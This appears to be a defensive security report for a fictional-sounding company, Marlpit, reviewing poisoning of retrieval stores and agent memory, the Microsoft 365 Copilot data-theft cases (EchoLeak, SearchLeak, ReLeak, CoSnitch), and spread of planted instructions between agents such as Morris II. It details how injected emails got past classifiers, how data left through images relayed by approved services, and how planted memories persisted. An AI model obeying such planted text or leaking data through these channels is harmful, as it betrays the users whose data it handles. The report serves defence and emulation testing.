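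The 57.5-point difference between the best and worst designs probably overstates what Marlpit could gain by changing software. Korn kept only questions for which the search already returned a correct passage, and the recursive design reads far more than ten passages. Some of that design's advantage may come from comparing more genuine evidence, which a company with only one page on a subject could not supply.

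#### Splitting a falsehood between pages

InceptionRAG spreads a false claim over two passages, neither of which states it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the attacker wants the model to answer that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup. One passage says that Argentina won a different tournament, and the other says that the same team won both that tournament and the 2018 World Cup, so the model draws the false conclusion itself. With a filter that looks for passages receiving unusual attention from the model, the attack succeeded in 72.3% of cases, against at most 16.7% for earlier attacks.

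Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at combining the two statements. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, however, split evidence produced the attacker's answer for only 27 of 311 questions with a small model, and for none with a larger one under the paper's strictest count. InceptionRAG also adds phrases tuned to make the passages seem authoritative and connected, so the tuning may matter more than the splitting. A team without time to tune its text can probably expect the lower success rate.

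#### Eight defences against a varied set of pages

Several planted pages that repeat one claim tend to resemble each other, which gives a filter something to find. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, avoid this by giving each page a different style and a different reason for the same false answer. One more page casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer, without naming that answer or telling the model what to believe. They tested the method on two sets of public questions with stores of 2.7 and 5.2 million passages, first without any defence and then with each of these eight:

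| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Groups similar passages and has the model assess them |
| SeCon-RAG | Filters by meaning and grouping, then checks for conflicts |
| RAGuard | Removes passages with unusual wording or suspiciously high similarity to the question |
| RAGDefender | Looks for concentrated groups of similar passages |
| InstructRAG | Trains the model to explain which passages are useful |
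| Astute RAG | Compares the passages with what the model already knows |
| RobustRAG | Gets separate answers from separate passages and combines them |
| ReliabilityRAG | Maps contradictions and keeps a consistent, reliable set |

The attack matched or beat earlier ones in most combinations, and its largest gains came against defences that group passages or look for conflicts. An attempt counted as a success only if the system's response contained the false answer and left out the true one, which is a stricter standard than many tests use. The attackers wrote the pages without feedback from the defences, so a persistent attacker who could watch the results might do better.

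### Agent memory as a second store

Some agents keep notes from earlier sessions, such as facts about a user or records of how they completed a task, and search those notes later. This memory is a second retrieval store. An attacker can poison it without editing any document by getting the agent to write a false note itself.

*SMSR* (2026) summarises two of the best-known attacks. In MINJA, the attacker only sends the agent questions, which lead it to produce and save faulty reasoning. The agent later retrieves that reasoning as an example when helping another user. About 98% of attempts put a false record in memory. AgentPoison plants entries that the search returns when a question contains a particular trigger, and it succeeded end to end in 62.6% of cases.

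*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites MINJA's claimed attack success rate of more than 70% on most datasets once the record is in place. It adds that the original tests used largely idealised conditions. One such condition is a memory shared between users. If every Marlpit employee had a private memory, queries from the warehouse login could poison only that login's own memory.

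An attacker could try to get text into the memory of another employee's agent through a document or tool result that the agent reads. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines this path and criticises earlier work on it. One earlier attack had to store the same text hundreds of times, so software that removes duplicates would stop it.

Ordinary memory software can also weaken an attack by accident. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that AgentPoison and MINJA work less well when a model summarises entries before saving them, because the summary may lose the trigger wording or part of the reasoning. *SMSR* reports that attacks are also less effective when the memory is already full of genuine records, as Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found too. A new employee's assistant may therefore be easier to poison than one with a year of notes.

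According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents perform better on long tasks when they save and retrieve notes more readily, but this also gives attackers more openings. Companies that limit agents' memory to reduce the risk therefore give up some of that performance. Memory also makes poisoning harder to clean up, because notes that an agent made from a poisoned wiki page may remain after Marlpit deletes the page.

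### Which results apply to a company

The millions of passages in a Wikipedia test corpus give some protection against poisoning. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested its own attack on stores of 100,000 to 21 million passages. In the largest store, a planted passage still reached the top ten in 74.2% of searches, down from 86.4% in the smallest. The final success rate fell further, by 18.3 points. An earlier comparison of 13 attacks, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), also found that success dropped significantly on expanded versions of standard datasets.

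Whether a search returns planted text probably depends more on the number of good pages on the same subject than on the total number of pages. Marlpit may have 50,000 documents but only two about discounts on spare parts. Permissions further reduce the number of good pages a search can return, as the clerk's results showed. He's store of building rules had 850 passages, and every search returned the planted text. A department's wiki is closer to that store than to Wikipedia in how many pages it has on each subject.

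#### What the attacker can write and ask

About half the attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey assume that the attacker knows the target questions in advance. This assumption is not very realistic for the document assistant, because employees phrase questions in their own way. *Confundo* (2026) reports that slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness. But if the ticket agent searches the wiki using words from the ticket, an attacker who opens the ticket also chooses the question. The assumption would then hold at Marlpit for the agent that the emulation plan targets.

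An attacker can also have more write access than in the tests. Solanki et al. and Zhang et al. let the attacker add text but not change existing documents. An attacker with Marlpit's warehouse login can edit an established page, which already ranks well and which colleagues trust. However, the wiki records who made each edit, while a test corpus keeps no such record of added pages.

Many companies also split documents into short passages before indexing them. *Confundo* notes that this can break up planted text and make the search less likely to return it. A team that copies a published method could see it fail for this reason and wrongly conclude that the ticket agent resists poisoning.

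#### What the model already knows

A model may also have learned the correct answers to test questions about Wikipedia during training, which Korn acknowledges complicates his results. Public models have not learned what discount Marlpit gives long-standing customers, so they have no answer that would conflict with a false page. Attack success rates on public facts may therefore understate the risk to private ones. Astute RAG relies on comparing passages with what the model has learned, so it would presumably help Marlpit least with private facts.

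#### Documents that change

The test corpora stay fixed, while company documents change every day. A colleague may correct the planted page or write a better one that pushes it out of the top three results. Turnover also makes a false page harder to notice, because stores accumulate old and new versions of the same policy and employees expect them to disagree. In one test, the system repeated fabricated notices of amendments to the building rules in all 18 answers. Poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points, so the system gave wrong answers in much the same tone as right ones.

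#### ConfusedPilot

ConfusedPilot, which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin described in 2024, applies these ideas to Copilot for Microsoft 365, an enterprise product. An employee with ordinary write access adds a document to a shared location, and the assistant reads it while answering a colleague. Xu and colleagues group ConfusedPilot with attacks whose planted text carries instructions, and count it as poisoning because the attacker first inserts content into the store.

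The name refers to the confused deputy. The assistant reads company files with the asking employee's permission, but whoever wrote the planted document influences what it does with them. The researchers also reported that the cache used during retrieval could leak confidential data. A deleted document may therefore continue to influence the assistant until the index and any cached copies are updated. Marlpit's team should test this after the exercise by removing its page and repeating the question.

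ConfusedPilot is easier to carry out than PoisonedRAG in one way, because any employee can add a document. But the attacker has to be an insider or have an employee's login, as in Marlpit's exercise.

### Defences and what they cost

Most defences act after the search. Xu and colleagues counted 42 papers that mainly attack the contents of the store and only four that mainly defend them. More work has gone into filtering the search results. *GuardRAG* by Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) looks for groups of similar passages, and *RAGuard* by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) tests each passage's influence on the answer. One of the eight defences in *Divide and Doubt* is also called RAGuard but is a different system.

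| Defence | Result under attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved documents (He) | Kept every document outside the list from supplying passages | No measurable loss of correct answers in one configuration, 32 points in another |
| Check of the answer against its cited source (He) | Refused 69–80% of poisoned questions | Up to 74 points of accuracy with a clean store |
| Filter for groups of passages (Jiao and colleagues) | Average ASR from 0.8% to 16.2%, with five planted passages per question | Removed 0–10% of genuine passages |
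| Filter for influence on the answer (Kumar and colleagues) | ASR of zero in every completed test with the filter | Six times as many runs of the model |

The figures can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different stores, attacks and definitions of success. But they show why a company should ask how many correct answers were lost whenever a vendor reports a low attack success rate, since a system that refuses everything has a rate of zero.

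#### Checking where text came from

A provenance check admits text according to its source. The implementation by He compared each document with a list of official ones and withheld any that weren't on it, without judging whether the content was true. This is a strong defence against new pages. At Marlpit, though, the attacker edits an existing page, so the list would have to identify a particular version of each page rather than just its title, and someone would have to approve each later edit.

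In LightRAG, the system tested, He also found a way around the check. LightRAG builds a graph of the things and relationships that documents mention, with a short description of each, but the descriptions don't record their source. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model through the graph for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. Planted text could take the same route. Any summary, graph or memory that Marlpit's software derives from a page needs to keep a link to that page, or the check will miss it.

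#### Controlling who can read and write

The usual access control doesn't deprive entitled employees of correct answers, but it lets through a false page that everyone may read, so Marlpit also has to restrict who can edit pages. It could let the ticket agent search only procedures that a few named people can edit, while leaving the rest of the wiki open to staff. Corrections would then take longer, since a warehouse employee who spotted an error in a procedure would have to ask someone else to fix it.

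Keeping sources in separate databases may also help retrieval resist poisoning. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) reports that attacks were more successful when several databases held copies of the false content, but that adding clean databases partly offset this effect by supplying competing evidence.

#### Filtering the passages

GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then gives each group a suspicion score:

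*S* = *r* × log(*n* + 1) × 1/(*σ* + *ε*)

Here *r* is the group's similarity to the question, *n* is the number of passages in it, *σ* is their average distance from the group's centre, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The software deletes the group with the highest score if it has at least three passages. This method is suited to countering attacks like PoisonedRAG, whose passages resemble each other. In 862 of the 900 cases that Jiao and colleagues examined, all the planted passages that the search returned fell into one group.

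GuardRAG's minimum group size of three protects genuine passages, but it also means that the filter misses Marlpit's single planted page. In a company, three editions of a genuine discount policy could form the kind of relevant, compact group that GuardRAG deletes. GuardRAG deleted up to 10% of genuine passages in tests on public question sets, so a company would have to measure its own loss.

Kumar and colleagues instead ask how the answer changes when one passage is missing. For each passage they compute

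*A* = (1 − *s*) + *λ* × max(0, Δ*H*)

where *s* is the similarity between the answers with and without that passage, Δ*H* is the fall in the model's uncertainty when the passage is absent, and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. They remove the passage with the highest score. With five passages, the model has to run six times before it produces the final answer.

This could catch a single false page, which GuardRAG can't. But two planted pages making the same claim might both go undetected, because removing either one would leave the answer unchanged. Kumar and colleagues used false passages that a language model wrote, without tuning them against the search. They have not yet tested PoisonedRAG itself, and they exclude planted instructions.

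Solanki and colleagues report that a filter found all 24 planted rules without removing a genuine one. However, they set its threshold in the gap they had observed between the genuine and planted rules, so the result shows that a threshold could separate those two sets, but not where it should be set for the next attacker's rules. The filter also relies on every genuine rule fitting one of three neat categories, which is true of few company wikis.

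#### Combining separate answers

RobustRAG uses answer aggregation, which gives passages to the model separately and combines the results, so that one false page can't influence how the model reads the others. Zhang and colleagues propose a related defence, HODOR, against attacks that depend on joining two passages.

Solanki and colleagues point out that the method assumes genuine passages outnumber planted ones. It would protect the sales manager if two of her three pages gave the right discount. In the worked example, only the discount agreement gives it, so the false figure and the true one would get one vote each. The method also handles questions that need two pages poorly, because no copy of the model sees both. Korn's debate system left some questions unanswered, which is a warning about this drawback, although debate is more elaborate than simple voting.

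The restricted set of procedures looks like the best place to start for the ticket agent, because it deals with a single planted page and doesn't require judging whether the page is true. It would not work for the document assistant's access to mail, because people outside Marlpit write to its staff every day and the assistant is meant to read what they send.

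## Attacks from outside: the Microsoft 365 Copilot cases

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text that a mail-reading assistant may read. Since 2025, security researchers have shown several times that an outsider's text could make Microsoft's Copilot assistants send private data to a stranger. Microsoft has patched all the flaws described here, so the cases also show which weaknesses came back after a fix.

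To steal data this way, an attacker has to get text into the model's context, reach something worth stealing and get it out of the company. The route out is the exit channel. Three of the published attacks worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that companies buy:

| Attack | Entry | Data reached | Exit channel | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Email | Whatever is in Copilot's context | Image, relayed by a Microsoft service | Asks Copilot a question |
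| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Link | Mail, calendar and files she can open | Image, relayed by Bing | Clicks the link |
| ReLeak (December 2026) | Email | Mail, files and other data she can open | Image relayed by Bing, generated file, or code sandbox | Makes a normal request that involves the email |

Researchers call EchoLeak and ReLeak "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything in it, although she still has to use Copilot.

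### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and told Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). They published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Fortune (2025) reports that they had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned.

Microsoft already had classifiers, which it calls XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) classifiers, meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. Itay Ravia of Aim explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) that the email got past them because it read like instructions to its recipient. Business email is full of such instructions, which makes it hard for a classifier to distinguish requests meant for a human from those meant for a machine.

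The email also had to come up in a search. The researchers didn't know how Copilot ranked text, so they wrote one long message that covered many common workplace subjects. If the software split it into passages, each passage could match a different question.

Once Copilot retrieved the email, its instructions could draw on everything else in the context, including the conversation so far and any files or messages fetched for the answer. The researchers then needed a way to get the data out, and they removed the employee's part in it one step at a time:

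1. In the first version, Copilot displayed a link with the stolen data in its address, and the employee had to click it.
2. The researchers replaced the link with an image, because a browser requests images automatically. Microsoft's page blocked this by letting the browser load images only from approved domains.
3. They found an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request, but the employee first had to accept an invitation.
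4. They found another approved service that worked without an invitation.

The attacker could also use the email to tell Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the employee would have had little reason to look for it.

EchoLeak shows that an assistant can leak company data just by answering questions, if a browser displays the answer and loads whatever images the answer links to. Marlpit's document assistant may therefore be at risk, even though it looks like the safest of the company's three systems because it has no tools for sending messages or changing records.

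Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot is a confused deputy because it uses the employee's access on behalf of the sender.

### SearchLeak

In the SearchLeak attack, which the security firm Varonis published in June 2026, the attacker put text in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, so web filters were unlikely to flag it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). When the employee clicked the link, Copilot's enterprise search ran part of it as though she had typed it.

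This gave the attacker more control than EchoLeak did, because the attacker could choose what Copilot searched for and didn't have to wait for the user to ask a relevant question. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) demonstrated the theft of an email's subject line, which is short but can contain a login code.

The software put the attacker's text where the user's prompt belongs, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have followed it. The instruction escalation therefore required no mistake by the model. A filter that checks only incoming documents would have missed the attack, because the text did not arrive in a document.

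The data again left through an image. Microsoft's software made images harmless only once an answer was finished, but the browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it and requested the image before this clean-up ran. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was an approved domain and had appeared in the list Ravia published a year earlier. Bing then fetched the attacker's address from its own servers, where the browser's restrictions did not apply.

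### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and the same research group returned to Copilot with the help of AI agents. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three new zero-click attacks on 3 December 2026. The entry was again an email, and the XPIA protections again failed to stop it. Each attack had its own exit channel and its own number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine gives these details:

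| Exit channel | How the data left | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer (CVE-2026-124115) | Bing fetched an address containing the data | 15 November |
| Generated file (CVE-2026-124132) | Microsoft's background software opened an address inside the file | 11 November |
| Code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501) | Code that Copilot ran contacted an outside server directly | 17 September |

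The file channel worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot saved the file to the company's storage and that the data could leave after the chat had ended. A defender who watched only the conversation would have missed the leak.

The sandbox is an isolated environment where Copilot runs code. According to Microsoft's documentation, it blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers got data out. Marlpit's team should therefore test whether a control works as its supplier describes.

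The researchers showed each channel working separately but did not combine all three in one attack. Cato said it knew of no affected customers. According to Punto Informatico, the researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the sandbox fix took at most 50 days and the image fix at least 87.

### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Varonis also found two attacks on the consumer version of Copilot. Neither is evidence of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, though press coverage tends to group them with the attacks on that product.

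Varonis published Reprompt, an attack on Copilot, in January 2026. One click on a link made Copilot run the attacker's request and then keep taking new ones from the attacker's server, even after the user had closed the chat. Brodt and colleagues would call this command and control. The link did not show what the attacker had taken, because the later requests came from the server. The Hacker News reports that the safeguard against leaks applied only to the first request, and that enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

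Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* calls the attack fundamentally different from EchoLeak because the user doesn't have to type anything, though the user does have to click a link, which EchoLeak didn't require. Which condition is easier to meet depends on the company. For example, staff who use the assistant all day but distrust links would be more exposed to an EchoLeak-style attack.

CoSnitch followed in August. Once a victim clicked a link, the attacker could search the victim's connected mail, calendar and file storage, and extract the data through Copilot's ordinary ability to fetch a web page. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) discusses the danger to enterprises at length, but both it and Alger's *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* (2026) name the product as Copilot Personal. Companies still have some reason to care, since an employee may connect a personal assistant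 to accounts that hold work files.

CoSnitch also included memory poisoning. When the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page made Copilot save an instruction to its long-term memory. The summary looked normal. In one example, the planted memory was a claim that a known software flaw posed no risk, which could affect Copilot's advice in later conversations.

The planted memory survived the end of the session, a password change and re-enrolment of the device. Those measures shut out someone who has stolen access to an account, but the memory is part of the account itself. An incident response plan that ends with a password reset would therefore leave it in place. Varonis describes the memory as persisting "forever", although its report also explains that the user can delete it in the memory settings.

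The business version may have had a similar problem. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes other flaws, now patched, in both versions of Copilot. The talk has one chapter on memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot and another on combining persistence with data theft, and it covers consumer Copilot only in an encore.

### How the finders' accounts compare with Microsoft's

Microsoft patched the flaws that the finders reported, so the two sides agree on most of the facts. They differ more on how serious the flaws were. Microsoft told Fortune that it had dealt with EchoLeak before any customers were affected. Ravia also knew of no victims, but said that most organisations using Copilot had probably been at risk and that no administrator setting would have protected them. Both can be right, because a flaw can put customers at risk without anyone exploiting it.

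Microsoft runs the servers, so it is better placed than the firm that found a flaw to say whether anyone used it. That firm's statement that it has seen no abuse is weaker evidence. Varonis says the outgoing request in CoSnitch looked the same as any other request Copilot made to fetch a page, so an outside firm would have had little to notice.

Sources disagree about SearchLeak's severity and about who rated it "critical". Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes that label to Varonis, while The Hacker News attributes it to Microsoft. Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10 because the attack requires the victim to act. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, assuming the victim did not have to act. Varonis's description of the attack includes a click, so Microsoft's assumption is accurate, though clicking a link to a genuine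 Microsoft address requires little of the victim.

These scores are a poor guide to what a company should worry about. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that CoSnitch received 8.8, even though it affected the consumer product. The scoring system also counts an attacker's ability to change data, which may explain the higher figure. When Infosecurity Magazine reported on the three ReLeak flaws, the public catalogue still had only reserved numbers without descriptions for two of them, so a company that relied on it would have learned only about the sandbox.

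The finders sell protection against this kind of attack, so they have an interest in making their discoveries sound important. Ravia calls EchoLeak a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity" and recommends Aim's own guardrails. But the attack he describes copies data without altering it, so it damages confidentiality rather than integrity.

### Why patches did not end the problem

Microsoft's filter missed the attackers' emails in 2025 and again in 2026. This does not show that the filter is useless. Researchers publish the messages that worked, and the cases don't reveal how many others the filter stopped. But even a good filter gives limited protection against someone who can keep writing. Suppose that it stops 95% of malicious emails and that an attacker sends 20, each with an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one passes is

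1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, and the blocked emails might alert someone. An email that passes the filter must also come up in a search, and the model must then follow the email's instructions. Even so, Marlpit can't treat the filter as a boundary the way it treats a file permission.

Exit channels should be easier to close, because a rule about which addresses a browser may contact is ordinary code and works the same way however the attacker words the email. But in four of the five exit channels used against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a Microsoft service fetched an outside address on the attacker's behalf. The approved list restricted the browser's requests but not the requests that approved services then made. Blocking one such service left the others available. Varonis therefore advises companies to check their approved lists for any service that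 fetches user-supplied addresses.

Safeguards also failed because of timing. SearchLeak's image loaded before the clean-up, and Reprompt's safeguard checked only the first request. A control has to act whenever data could leave, which is harder when the software displays answers as the model writes them.

The Cato researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their best evidence is the renewed use of Bing to extract data, which they reported within ten weeks of Varonis publishing SearchLeak. Infosecurity Magazine does not say whether the attacks used the same Bing function, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's earlier fix failed or covered something else. The file and sandbox channels suggest a separate problem, which is that each feature that lets an assistant make or run something may add another way for data to leave. Developers have to find every such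 route because an attacker needs only one.

Ravia proposes limiting what outside text can do once it is in the context, so that an email from outside the company cannot draw on internal data. Software that enforced this rule would have stopped EchoLeak regardless of the email's wording or the channel used to send the data out. It would also stop the assistant from comparing a supplier's emailed quote with the current contract for a Marlpit buyer, which is the sort of job the assistant is for. A milder rule would allow the comparison but block all outgoing requests from any conversation that contains outside text. SearchLeak would get around either rule unless the software also treated text from a link as untrusted.

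### What an emulation team can take from the cases

EchoLeak and ReLeak give a team good reason to start an exercise with an outsider's text already in an assistant's context. Researchers twice got such text into the context of a widely used product, despite a filter built to prevent it. Repeating that step would take time that the team could use to test what an attacker can do next. Aim needed three months, which is longer than most exercises can allow, though a patient attacker could take that long.

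The cases don't justify every starting point, though. EchoLeak let the attacker influence one employee's assistant, which had her read permissions, but it did not give the attacker her login, which is where Marlpit's exercise begins. Stolen mail might supply a login, since Varonis points out that messages often contain login codes and password-reset links, but Varonis does not describe logging in as a victim. If Marlpit wants to cite these cases as its reason for assuming access, it should add a second starting point, an email in a test employee's mailbox.

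The evidence is also stronger for products that many companies share. An attacker can buy a Copilot subscription and practise on it, but has no copy of Marlpit's ticket agent to study. These attacks look Demonstrated in ATLAS's terms, since none of the accounts identifies a real attacker who used them.

Replaying a published attack would mostly test Microsoft's patch. The team learns more from testing the general form against Marlpit's own systems, using invented data and a server that it controls:

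| Question | What the team looks for |
|---|---|
| Does mail from outside reach the model? | A harmless marker from a test email in the log of retrieved passages |
| Can displaying an answer contact an outside server? | A request on the team's server, including while the answer is still appearing |
| Can an approved service pass a request on? | Any service on the approved list that fetches addresses for users |
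| Can a generated file or running code contact the outside? | A request during the chat or in the hours after it |
| Does a saved instruction outlast the session? | A harmless test note that still affects answers after a new login and password change |

If a test attack fails, that result applies only to the version running that day. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and CoSnitch without customers having to install anything, and it can add a feature that opens a new route for data to leave in the same way. The team should record the date and which features were on, and repeat the tests whenever the assistant or its approved list changes.

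Even if the model refuses every planted instruction, the team can run the exit tests by having a test user ask the assistant directly for an answer that contains an image from an outside server. If the browser loads the image, Marlpit needs to close that exit, regardless of how the model would have handled a stranger's email. At the end of the exercise, the team deletes its test emails and checks the assistant's memory for anything those emails left there.

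## Moving between connected tools and agents

The Copilot attacks ended once data left one employee's assistant. Marlpit's attacker can't reach the finance agent directly, because that agent never reads the wiki. The planted page has to influence the ticket agent, which then has to influence the finance agent. This is lateral movement, even though the attacker never logs in to anything new.

### What crosses each link

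An intruder in an office network can move between computers by using stolen passwords or by exploiting software flaws. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, often exploits such flaws automatically. According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), each conventional worm carries a set of exploits chosen in advance, so it works poorly on machines its author did not expect.

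The same planted text can work on agents from different suppliers, because they can all process the same English sentence and none of them needs to have a software bug. But it works only some of the time, whereas a stolen password works until someone changes it.

| Route | What crosses the link | What has to happen at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Login or software flaw | A password or exploit code | The computer accepts the password or runs the code |
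| Shared document | Text that the attacker wrote | A search returns the text and the model acts on it |
| Message between agents | Text that the sending agent's model wrote | The receiving agent treats it as a request |
| Tool output | Text from whoever controls the tool or its data | The model uses it to choose the next action |
| Stored credential | A password or access key from a file, memory or tool setting | A service accepts it |

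An attacker who works through documents, messages or tool output controls only part of what an agent reads, and sees no reply unless something sends one back. But if the attacker gets the agent to reveal a stored access key, they can use it directly, as in an ordinary intrusion, whatever the model does afterwards.

### Marlpit as a directed graph

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. Here, an arrow means that one point can change what the next one contains or does. An agent that reads the wiki therefore has an arrow coming from the wiki, even though the agent starts the search. Marlpit's graph has these arrows:

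- Warehouse login → wiki and tickets
- Wiki → ticket agent and document assistant
- Tickets → ticket agent
- Ticket agent → record-editing tool → customer records
- Ticket agent → messaging tool → finance agent
- Suppliers → invoices → finance agent
- Finance agent → proposal tool → approval queue → approver
- Document assistant → approver

A target is reachable if a path of arrows leads to it from the attacker's starting point *s*:

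*R*(*s*) = { *v* : a path leads from *s* to *v* }

The emulation plan follows the path from the warehouse login through the wiki, the ticket agent and the finance agent to the approval queue. The ticket agent's model writes its own message to the finance agent, so the attack can continue as long as that message includes the attacker's request, even in different words.

Removing an arrow shows how much a control could achieve at best:

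| Change | Customer records | Approval queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reachable | Reachable |
| Warehouse staff can read the wiki but not edit it | Reachable through a ticket | Reachable through a ticket |
| Ticket agent stops reading the wiki | Reachable through a ticket | Reachable through a ticket |
| Ticket agent can read customer records but not edit them | Unreachable | Reachable |
| Ticket agent can't message the finance agent | Reachable | Unreachable |
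| Finance agent reads tickets itself and receives no messages | Reachable | Reachable |

Locking the wiki alone protects neither target, because the attacker can also write in a ticket. It is still worth doing, since a poisoned page can affect every ticket on its subject, while text in a ticket affects only that ticket. Every path from the warehouse login to the approval queue uses the link between the two agents, so Marlpit can block those paths by cutting that link. Suppliers could still reach the queue through their invoices.

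The last row of the table is easy to get wrong. Read-only access to tickets sounds safe for the finance agent, but it gives anyone who opens a ticket a direct route into the agent's context. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, because untrusted text can change how the model chooses its next action. They describe the pattern behind persistent spread as

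*W*(*f*, *t*₁) ≺ *R*(*f*, *t*₂) ≺ *A*(*t*₃)

where *W* writes attacker-influenced text to a store *f*, *R* later brings that text before a model, *A* is a high-risk action, and ≺ means "happens before". The graph leaves out this order. If a colleague restores the wiki page before the ticket agent retrieves it, the path exists but the attack fails.

The graph also shows that the human check is less independent than it looks. If the approver asks the document assistant whether a new supplier is genuine, a second false wiki page could lead the assistant to answer yes, making the false payment look legitimate.

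### How an attacker finds the links

Marlpit's security team can draw the graph from its own configuration. An attacker has to discover what each agent knows and can call.

*A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how the security firm Zenity did this on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents without code. Microsoft had published a video of a customer-service agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey, and Zenity made a simplified replica. The agent watched a mailbox for customer emails. For each one, it looked up which employee handled that customer, fetched the customer's history from a Salesforce database, and emailed the employee, with no person checking its work.

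Zenity sent the mailbox a plain-text email posing as a correction to the agent's instructions. The agent replied to the outside address with the names of its knowledge sources. Another email got it to list its tools with their descriptions. The list included tools for sending email and fetching customer records, as well as an internal search tool that Copilot Studio adds itself. The attacker now knew what the agent was connected to and what to call each tool in later instructions.

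The attack needed a mailbox that anyone could write to and an email tool that accepted any recipient. Zenity ran it against its own replica of McKinsey's agent on Copilot Studio, a commercial platform, so the test is evidence about that platform in mid-2025, not about McKinsey's actual agent. Sharbat gives no success rate.

Marlpit's ticket agent has no email tool, so the attacker would see no obvious way back to the warehouse login in a list of the agent's tools. The attacker would probably learn more by asking the document assistant how refunds and payments work.

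### Morris II

The idea that text could spread by itself is almost as old as indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described a test with a simulated email tool in which a message instructed the assistant to send the same instruction to every contact. The paper compared such prompts to worms.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm that spreads between AI email assistants and named it Morris II after the internet worm of 1988. An attacker emails someone whose assistant saves incoming messages in a retrieval database. When the assistant later drafts an email, it may retrieve the attacker's message. The model then copies that message into the draft, along with private details from other emails. Once the recipient's assistant saves the new email, the cycle can start again.

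The researchers tested this on their own email assistant, using 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the search returned 20 emails, the full attack of retrieval, copying and theft succeeded about 20% of the time when the model wrote replies or expanded drafts. It succeeded less often when the model wrote an email from a subject line alone, because the search returned the planted message less often.

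The 20% figure may not carry over to a working mailbox. Each test mailbox held only 101 emails, so each search returned about a fifth of them. In a mailbox with thousands of emails, the planted one would have to outrank far more emails to be retrieved. On the other hand, Cohen and colleagues counted only exact copies, and an altered copy might also have worked.

Copying was much more reliable than retrieval. In a separate test that assumed the search had returned the message, copying and theft together succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop, but the success rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth.

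Morris II could not control where it spread because the email program set the recipient and the model wrote only the text. Stolen details therefore went to the victims' contacts rather than to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the work as proof of feasibility, not as evidence of a worm on public email systems.

Cohen and colleagues also built a filter called Virtual Donkey, which looks for text that appears in both the model's input and its output. In their tests, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. It would protect Marlpit less, because the ticket agent can pass on a request for payment without copying the text that prompted it.

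### Interference with messages between agents

Researchers have studied messages between agents less than other attack routes. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that attack benchmarks largely neglect these messages and that self-spreading prompts were among the attacks with the fewest defences.

The Agent-in-the-Middle experiments are the most detailed test of how the arrangement of agents matters. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, let an attacker's model read the messages meant for one agent and send that agent instructions based on them. The attacker could not touch the other agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. These are the results with AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents:

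| Design | How messages flow | Changed the answer to biology questions | Added unwanted code to a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| Tree | Lower agents discuss, then report to a parent | 40.7% | 90.4% |
| Complete | Every agent talks to every other | 43.9% | 96.3% |
| Random | Connections change for each task | 51.5% | 82.6% |

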